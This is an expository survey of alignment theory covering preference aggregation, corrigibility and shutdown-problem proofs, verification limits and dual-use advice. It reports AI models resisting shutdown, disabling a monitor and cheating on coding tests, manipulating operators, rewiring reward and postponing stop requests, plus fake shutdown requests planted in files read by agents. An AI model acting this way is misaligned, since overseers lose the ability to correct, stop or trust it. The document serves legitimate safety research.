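
Knowing how people go wrong can make an AI more dangerous. An AI that understands a smoker's planner as well as the smoker's values can predict when the cravings will be strongest. It could use that prediction to help the smoker, by suggesting a walk, or to manipulate them, by offering a cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to define an AI as manipulating people, or overriding their preferences, when it pushes them into situations where they choose very badly by their own reward function.

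Greater capability can improve a model's understanding of people without making it more willing to help them. Observing the model's behavior isn't enough to determine its goals, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to AI systems as well as to people. But developers have other evidence, because they choose how the model is trained and can examine its network.

### Combining the values of many people

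A model that has learned what each person wants and tries to help still has to decide what to do when people disagree. Suppose three people rank an AI's possible responses to someone who describes a medical symptom.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Diagnosis | General information | Referral to a doctor |
| Ben | General information | Referral to a doctor | Diagnosis |
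| Carla | Referral to a doctor | Diagnosis | General information |

Two of the three prefer a diagnosis to general information, two prefer general information to a referral, and two prefer a referral to a diagnosis. So whichever of these the AI gives, a majority would prefer another.

In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

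- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

This is an inconsistency result, so no amount of data or intelligence gets around it.

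*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) adapts the theorem to systems that learn from a sample of people's opinions. In its model, each piece of data is one person's ranking of the options on one issue. A mechanism must use a finite sample to settle all the issues at once, and it can choose only from a limited set of combinations of outcomes, such as those a language model can learn.

If every issue has two options, the mechanism can choose the available combination that agrees with the most votes in the sample. With enough votes, its choice is almost as good for the whole population as the best available combination. In Qiu's bound, halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many votes, and a more flexible set of combinations also takes more.

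With three or more options and no limit on the combinations of preferences, Arrow's problem returns. Qiu proved that no mechanism can always meet three conditions together: respecting unanimous preferences, satisfying independence, and settling, as the sample grows, on a definite order for any two options between which the population isn't evenly split. Arrow's condition against dictators is unnecessary here because the mechanism treats everyone in the sample alike.

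Qiu also found what causes the conflict when the combinations are limited. Qiu calls the order "u above v" privileged if, whenever a system could rank v above u, it could also swap the two and leave everything else unchanged. The impossibility holds if privileged orders form a loop of at least three options, such as u above v, v above w and w above u. For each pattern without such a loop, Qiu proved that a mechanism can meet all the conditions for at least one set of combinations, but did not prove this for every set.

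Developers who train on human comparisons usually give up independence. They typically fit a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If people compare every pair equally often, and the model can give each answer any score, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. Suppose three of five raters share Anna's ranking and two share Ben's. The diagnosis wins 6 comparisons, general information wins 7, and the referral wins 2, so the reward model gives general information the highest score. If the developers had left out the referral, the diagnosis would have won 3 to 2.

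This result isn't necessarily bad, since two raters put the diagnosis last and nobody puts general information last. But a model's preference between two answers can then depend on which other answers its developers included. They could avoid this by choosing a different rule, but that rule would violate one of the other conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a large literature since Arrow has studied the effects of weakening each condition.

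Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so another way to avoid its conclusion is to measure how strongly each person cares and add up the results. But the total then depends on each person's units, which are ambiguous. If Anna values a park at 1 and a car park at 0, and Ben has the opposite values, the total is a tie. Doubling all of Ben's numbers breaks the tie in favour of the car park without changing anything Ben would do. To fix the units, Amin and Singh set a person's worst state at 0 and best state at 1. Their rule works well for describing one person, but when values are added across people, it would give someone with a mild preference as much weight as someone whose life depends on the outcome.

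## Can a useful agent also accept being shut down?

An agent with the wrong goal does limited harm if people can switch it off in time. But under the conditions of the power-seeking theorems, most reward functions favour staying on, so a capable agent may try to prevent people from switching it off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown. Theorists have proved that several natural designs for such an agent fail, and every design that those proofs don't rule out lacks some desirable property.

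### What people want from an off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or try to get someone else to press it.
- Any agents it builds, including its successors, also obey the button.
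- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple program meets these requirements easily because it can't think of disabling the button or deceiving the people near it, but the requirements become difficult to meet once an agent is capable of forming such plans.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for its normal work, and its programmers add a reward for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the agent doesn't interfere, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press it. The agent can ensure that the button is pressed or that it isn't, but either action reduces its total reward by 1. The table shows the agent's expected reward for each choice.

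| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

Soares and colleagues proved in general that if the reward for shutting down is too low, an agent will accept a loss to keep its shutdown button from being pressed, and if the reward is too high, it will accept a loss to get the button pressed. An agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

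*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving agents the goal of being shut down, so that an AI that gains access to its own off switch uses it. This design drops the requirement that the agent not try to get the button pressed. The agent therefore has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing it, a risk the paper deliberately accepts and argues is not so serious.

### Making the agent indifferent

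In the table, a reward of 10 works only while normal work is worth between 8 and 12, and this range shrinks if interfering becomes cheaper. If the agent's prospects improve beyond it, the agent will again pay to avoid shutdown. Stuart Armstrong's method of "utility indifference" keeps shutting down exactly as valuable as normal work by adding a correction to the utility of shutting down:

correction = E[normal utility | no press] − E[shutdown utility | press]

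The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, and it still shuts down if someone does. Soares and colleagues proved that, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues its normal goal and believes nobody will press it.

An agent with that belief has no reason to make its successors obey the button. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command, because the correction cancels any loss it would suffer if the machinery kept running after a press.

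The agent also has a reason to press the button after bad news. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, then the coin landed heads whenever the button isn't pressed. The agent therefore expects 10 and builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would happen if nobody pressed the button might fix the coin problem. They found the successor problem harder, because an agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as before won't use any resources to keep its successors obedient. They concluded that no existing design met all five requirements.

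### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption that the agent knows what it should maximize. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's proposed action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −8, so deferring is worth 5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that letting a perfectly rational human decide is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could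 turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision tells the robot which it is.

If the human decides wrongly with probability p, deferring is worth 5(1 − p) − 4p, or 5 − 9p. This beats acting at once only when p is below 4/9. The robot tolerates far fewer mistakes if it is already fairly sure that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
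|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

People would sometimes want an agent to refuse to be shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation can also lead an agent to refuse when it is confident and wrong. It also means an agent may become less willing to defer as it learns more about people's preferences. Designers could keep the agent artificially unsure of those preferences, but it would then choose worse actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions available.

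*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved a more general version of the model, which allows any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that if the human isn't fully rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must be uncertain.

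However, an agent that is uncertain about what people prefer may still not defer to them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons. The agent might not value learning, since some theories of rational choice allow an agent to turn down free information. Or it might value learning but not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer. Its decision also depends on how often it expects people to be wrong, so an agent that wrongly thinks people are confused will ignore them even if they are right.

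The agent must also be uncertain about the goal itself, not just about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent whose programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction but leave it to find out how. Such an agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Why any preference is enough

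Thornley's theorems don't assume that the agent is trying to help anyone. Besides the assumptions about transitivity, backward induction and tampering described earlier, the first theorem has three about preferences:

- Whether the agent prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between two prospects to which it is indifferent.

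Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can reduce this to 5 per cent. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when no one presses the button, the theorem implies that it will reliably reduce the chance of a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen when someone does, it will try to cause a press.

So the agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects. This is hard to arrange if the agent can compare every pair of options. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down now and continuing to work for 10 coins. If it prefers 11 coins to 10, it must also prefer working for 11 coins to shutting down, so one extra coin is enough to make it interfere with the button. Thornley proved two more theorems and argues that the three together suggest that agents meeting conditions that seem innocuous will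 often try to influence the button, even when that means giving up something they value.

### Agents that don't compare long runs with short ones

Thornley's solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to drop the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The paper proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers 11 coins in five steps to 10 coins in five steps, but has no preference between either of these and any two-step trajectory.

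Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. Suppose the agent values coins and will run for either two steps or five, and tampering with the shutdown button costs it one coin in either case. It won't tamper, even if tampering would make the longer run more likely.

| Choice | Coins in a two-step run | Coins in a five-step run | Chance of a five-step run | Expected coins |
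|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 4 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Tamper | 0 | 3 | 99% | 2.97 |

An agent that maximizes expected coins tampers with the shutdown button to make a longer run more likely. Thornley's agent ignores the chance of a longer run and considers only how many coins it would get at each run length. It gets more coins at each length by leaving the button alone, so it doesn't tamper.

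Thorstad objects that this also makes the agent ignore good reasons for running longer. He compares it to a person who doesn't pay their taxes because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. If a short run earned 1 coin and a long one earned 100, an agent that chose between them at random would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 100. This loss grows without limit as the long run's payoff increases.

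In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the proposal on small agents trained by reinforcement learning to collect coins in simple grids. An agent could lengthen its run by moving onto a button. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the researchers gave each agent two scores. The first measured how evenly the agent chose among run lengths. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often, 0.47 if it chooses one 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The second measured the coins the agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

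The agents came close to the maximum on both scores, so reinforcement learning can produce the pattern Thornley describes, at least in grids. But the second score doesn't count coins that an agent misses by ending its run early, which is the loss that worries Thorstad. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

### Agents that don't plan for their own future

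Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that Thornley's agents could still resist shutdown, because they would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Hudson's own design gives up the agent's concern for future rewards. It converts almost any goal into a corrigible one:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown.
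2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all such changes.
3. Reward the agent with that prediction as soon as it chooses, before the action takes effect, and give later rewards no weight.
4. Add a small bonus if the agent accepts changes.

Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a target, but the direct route crosses a tile that shuts it down half the time. A detour to disable the tile costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

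| Choice | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown if it comes. Hudson proved that the converted goal never gives the agent a reason to avoid changes that people request through an approved channel. Until someone requests a change, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, and that any other way of blocking a change leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

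Because the method guarantees equal performance, an agent whose original goal is harmful will do the same harm until somebody notices and intervenes, and Hudson accepts that this may be too late. An agent might also disable its off switch as a side effect of something else. Hudson extends the method with a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible, but this version assumes that developers can identify every action that would create one.

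Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the converted goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the converted goal, this fell to 1 per cent, although they still cheated in 92 per cent of cases. The result shows that these models can follow a fairly intricate instruction to accept shutdown. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if developers trained them on such a goal, and Hudson leaves that training for future work.

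### Putting permission ahead of the task

Nayebi (2025) begins *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by proving another impossibility result. No single reward function makes an agent meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every world with the following three features. After a shutdown action, the agent's reward is zero forever. Another action rewires its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any normal reward. The reward function mistakenly gives positive scores to some disasters.

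For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that normally gets at most 1 per step can collect at most 10 in total. If it rewires its reward to 2.5 per step, it collects 25. It will therefore rewire itself instead of pursuing its normal goal, and it won't shut down, because shutting down brings it nothing. This part of the proof assumes an agent that values reward itself, since an agent that wanted diamonds would gain nothing by changing a reward signal.

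Nayebi's design scores the agent on five things, in order of importance: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Each score is weighted heavily enough that the less important ones can't outweigh it. Suppose the scores for permission and truth are either 1 or −1, those for the switch and irreversible effects run from −1 to 0, and the task score runs from −10 to 10. Then weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Waiting leaves the off switch working, so an agent that waits for permission gets at least 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10, even if its other three scores are as low as possible. An agent that acts without permission gets at most −11, even if everything else goes perfectly, so the best policy is always to wait.

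A weighted sum of five scores is still a single number, although Nayebi presents it as a replacement for a single reward. The design avoids the impossibility result because it rewards the agent for asking permission as well as for results, and because the proofs assume a fixed limit on the reward at each step, which the rewiring action would break.

The main drawback is that a person has to approve every action, which would make an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour much less useful. The person must also pay attention. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent takes the worse option.

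Nayebi also proved that if developers learn the five scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors. But for agents that act over many steps, even in the best case, the weights can satisfy the theorem only if the discount factor is below a third. A reward two steps away would then count for less than a ninth of its value. For agents with higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping rewards. Measures of honesty and reversibility are also proxies, so a capable agent may find ways to score well on them without being honest or careful.

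### What a request adds

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that much of this work addresses a harder problem than necessary. To prevent an existential catastrophe, people need agents that shut down on request when their actions would otherwise cause one. It may not matter if an agent resists at other times, and an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe may be wise to encourage people to stop it.

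Thorstad then adds a step missing from Thornley's model, in which people can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. He compares this to telling a dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but may also prefer dropping it to disobeying.

A shutdown request can change the agent's choice in two ways. The agent may mind disobeying, contrary to Thornley's assumption about tampering, or it may treat the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose an agent values its work at 10 and a catastrophe at −10,000, and thinks that continuing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Continuing is then worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 1 in 100, continuing is worth about −90, and the agent shuts down without needing any special preference about the shutdown button.

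Like the off-switch game, this works only if the agent cares about the outcome and believes that the people making the request know something it doesn't. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair objection to treating Thornley's theorem as a forecast. But engineers also want an off switch for an agent that is wrongly sure its plan is harmless, and such an agent may dismiss the warning. An agent that obeys only in certain circumstances must also be able to recognize those circumstances.

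### How often language models comply

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) also tested whether language models shut down when told to. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

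Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by giving the reason for the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may have come from ambiguous instructions. The experiment also involved only one kind of task, in which continuing did no harm.

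*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of tasks. It used 150 recorded sessions of software work, 50 from each of three collections. Each of six shutdown requests was inserted, one at a time, at ten points in each session, which gave 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one collection, 1.4 per cent on another, and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

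Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without signatures. In some, the request was genuine. In others, they hid a false one in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the right response was to carry on. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
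| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The models that rarely ignored genuine unsigned shutdown requests were mostly also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution, because an attacker could easily disable a model that obeys every request. The theorems don't address this problem because they assume the agent knows when someone has pressed the real button.

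Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain every failure. In about 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of all tests, depending on the collection, a model confirmed that the request was genuine and still didn't comply. Models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In other cases, they agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

The tests probably looked artificial to the models. Two other models, acting as judges, put the probability that the Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts were evaluations at 97 per cent on average, compared with 79 per cent for transcripts based on real developers' sessions. The tests also covered only goals given to the models in their instructions, not any they might have acquired in training. Each test began when the request arrived, so a model that had manipulated its operator into never making one would have counted as fully compliant.

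## Can alignment be verified or guaranteed in advance?

Shutdown tests show how a model behaves in thousands of situations, but people want assurance about every situation it may meet. A proof provides this for some software. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program, which people trust because they can prove that it puts every possible list in order. Testing the program on individual lists could not establish this, however many it sorted correctly. Several theorems limit how far such proofs can extend to AI.

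### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour meets a given standard. The standard must concern what the program does, not how it is written, and must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs meet it and others don't. An example is "never deletes a file without permission".

Suppose somebody had a checker that always gave the right answer about this standard. They could then use it to find out whether any given program eventually stops:

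1. Take any program A and any input for it.
2. Write a new program B, which first runs A on that input in a sealed part of memory, where A can't touch any files. If A stops, B then deletes a file without permission.
3. Give B to the checker without running it.
4. If A never stops, B never reaches the deletion, so it meets the standard. If A stops, B breaks the standard. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether A stops.

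Turing proved that no program can answer that question correctly in every case, so the checker can't exist. Some standards require a program to do something, so a program that runs forever in silence would break them. For those standards, B should end with behaviour that meets the standard, and the same argument works with the answers reversed.

The proof assumes nothing about how the verifier works or how much time and memory it uses. It therefore applies to every verifier that is a program, including a superintelligent one.

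### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a checker could immediately certify that a program with no instructions for changing files will never delete one. A checker can also reject every program it can't prove safe. Some programming languages prevent certain errors this way, by accepting only programs written in a form that a computer can check, so they also reject some harmless programs.

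Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but observe that engineers could build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps. This approach is hard to apply to neural networks because they consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and no single multiplication is aligned or misaligned. Engineers would need larger building blocks that stay safe when combined.

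Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, and Agarwal notes that a language model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision isn't one. In principle, a verifier could try every input, but a model that reads only 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Studying the network's parameters may be quicker, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that the worst-case time to solve such problems grows faster than any polynomial in their size.

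A proof would also show only that the system meets the standard somebody wrote down. A program that provably never deletes a file might still overwrite every file with zeros. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* similarly objects that the resulting guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model of the world.

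### Recent arguments from undecidability

Agarwal considers three things people might want from a verifier: that it never certifies a misaligned system, that it never rejects an aligned one, and that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. No verifier can have all three, but any two are possible. For ordinary networks, this result assumes that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Exact solvers make neither kind of mistake on the networks they can handle, but may take exponentially long. Faster tools certify behaviour only over a limited range of inputs. A procedure that approves everything is fast and never rejects an aligned system, but it also certifies every misaligned one.

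A cautious developer would choose to reject some aligned systems. This is reasonable if the verifier still accepts at least one useful system, but the theorem does not establish whether it would.

Agarwal also argues that verifiers would face a second barrier even if computation were no obstacle, because they can test only finitely many inputs. In the paper's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above the system's threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so tests elsewhere can't distinguish them. But a tester who knows the standard can test 0.05, and a verifier who can read the threshold needs no tests.

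The second barrier therefore applies to testers who can't see inside a system and don't know where to look. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular code of 20 random letters, someone who tried a billion codes a second for a century would have about a 1 in 6 billion chance of finding it.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that any set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through. The argument adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that prints text x is longer than n bits." For large n, this is true of infinitely many texts, but no checker can prove it of any. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a text and print it. That program would be shorter than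 n bits, which contradicts the statement.

The reasoning is correct for statements about how long a program must be to print a prompt, but a guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without proving any such statement. A guardrail that accepts only the question "What is the weather today?" would block every harmful prompt, although it would be nearly useless. Vassilev's proof even relies on a program that goes through all the prompts a policy forbids, which assumes that a program can recognize them.

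Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that get past their guardrails and keep updating the rules. This advice doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. Language is ambiguous, and a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. The many successful attacks on real systems are also a better reason to follow the advice than the theorem is.

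*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses results from Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Ordinary computers show that these results imply little in practice. No procedure can predict what a computer will do with every possible program, but people know very well what it will do with a calculator program.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) cites Agarwal's theorems along with limits on monitoring. No procedure can always decide, while a sufficiently general system is running, whether an action will cause harm. Other researchers have constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The paper concedes that such results concern the worst case, but argues that the worst case is what matters for a general guarantee.

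The paper is right that no method can verify alignment for every possible system, but this doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable. Developers need only one capable system that they have good reason to trust, and undecidability doesn't rule that out. The paper's argument about scale is more persuasive. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day, so even very good test results may not be good enough.

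### How much agents must communicate to agree

Verifying alignment requires a standard, and people may have to agree on that standard with one another and with the AI. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much communication reaching that agreement takes.

In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect scores that differ by at most ε. Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, don't try to mislead one another and have unlimited computing power. Even so, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

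M × N² × log(1/ε)

The logarithm reflects the cost of precision, since it takes about 10 bits to state a number to within a thousandth. The N² reflects the number of pairs of agents. Nayebi's formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, ten agents who want to agree to within a thousandth need about 1,000 bits for each objective:

| Number of objectives | Bits needed | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
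| 5 | 5,000 | a paragraph of text |
| 1,000 | 1 million | a short book |
| 1 million | 1 billion | a thousand short books |
| One for each setting of 100 switches | about 10³³ | far more than people could ever exchange |

Agreeing on a few objectives is easy, and even a million might be manageable. Nayebi's conclusion that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable follows only if those values amount to an astronomical number of separate objectives, and if agreement about one gives almost no help with the others. Human values probably aren't like that, because a few principles cover many cases. Marklund and colleagues' assumption of independent outcomes is doubtful for the same reason.

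In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi defended modeling ideal agents by arguing that people should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient even for ideal agents. Real people are less rational and communicate less clearly, which makes agreement harder. But the bound is for the worst-case objectives and starting beliefs, so people who share a language and much of their outlook may need far less communication than the formula implies.

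Nayebi proves a higher bound for a class of methods in which the agents first arrive at shared starting beliefs and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs much. For these methods, the factor log(1/ε) becomes Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs were at the start. With a million states and ν at 0.5, the factor rises from about 10 to about 500,000. Nayebi also gives an algorithm by which ideal agents always reach agreement eventually, so the obstacle is the resources needed to reach it.

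Agents with limited computing power may do much worse. For two agents with a single objective, one of Nayebi's calculations gives a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long. However, this is an upper limit for one algorithm, and another algorithm might be much faster.

Nayebi also shows that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling can easily miss a disagreement about something rare. A million samples will miss a one-in-a-million event 37 per cent of the time. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable when there are very many states, but the proof does not show that an AI will find and exploit the disagreements that sampling misses. People who already know of a rare danger can also tell an AI about it directly.

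Nayebi recommends focusing on the situations that matter most for safety and on short lists of objectives, such as the five in his design for corrigible agents.

### Whether pretraining has already paid the cost

In an online discussion of these results, one commenter objected that language models may get most of the necessary information from human text during pretraining, so developers would only have to point to what the model has already learned.

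Nayebi replied that this doesn't avoid the bound. A short pointer works only if the model has already narrowed down a vast number of possibilities, and the bound applies wherever that happens. The commenter agreed but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. A training set of 30 trillion tokens contains roughly 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

Both points are correct, and the second matters more in practice. For two agents who want to agree to within a thousandth, the formula gives about 40 bits per objective. If only one bit in a million of the training text were useful information about values, that would still be enough for 25 million objectives. Pretraining therefore makes the bound much less worrying for any number of objectives that people could plausibly list, though it would not help with an exponentially large number of unrelated ones. Developers still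 have to find the right pointer and make the model act on what it points to.

### Advice that both sides can read

Even an AI whose values people had fully verified might help the wrong person. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they then said they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and asked what to expect, the model listed tactics that a bully could use as well as a victim.

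Mattsson and colleagues asked whether a cleverer answer from an AI could help only the defender against an attack. In their model, the defender and the attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both can read the AI's advice.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker will raid one of two warehouses and the defender can guard only one. The defender loses 3 if the attacker raids the north warehouse unguarded, 1 if the attacker raids the south unguarded, and nothing if the raided warehouse is guarded. The defender should guard the north three quarters of the time, because the expected loss is then 0.75 whichever warehouse the attacker raids. Once the attacker knows this, it can find its best strategy by solving one equation. If the attacker raids the north with probability q, the defender loses 1 − q on average by guarding the north and 3q by guarding the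 south. The attacker's best strategy makes these losses equal, so q is a quarter.

Either side could solve this game alone, but a game with thousands of options may take a long sequence of calculations. Mattsson and colleagues proved that in almost all zero-sum games, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. Computer scientists generally believe this is easier than solving the game from scratch, because many processors can share the work.

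Suppose the attacker can solve such equations, and can also do any calculation that the defender can. Then no AI can meet all three of these conditions:

- In every game, the defender learns enough to find the best defence.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to find the best attack.
- Both receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem holds no matter how capable the AI is. If the attacker can't solve every game unaided, the AI can satisfy any two of the conditions by advising only the defender, advising both sides, or staying silent, depending on the pair.

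The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can work out, not by what the defender loses. In the warehouse game, a defender who follows the advice loses 0.75 on average, even against an attacker who has read it. Without advice, the defender might have guarded the wrong warehouse more often and lost more. Public advice can therefore be worth giving even though it helps the attacker.

In a second model, the AI has extra information instead of extra computing power. A treasure worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and the attacker each search one. If only one picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise each gets half.

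| What the AI does | What happens | Defender's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | Both guess | 1/2 |
| Tells only the defender | The defender is always right, and the attacker is right half the time | ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4 |
| Tells both | Both are always right | 1/2 |

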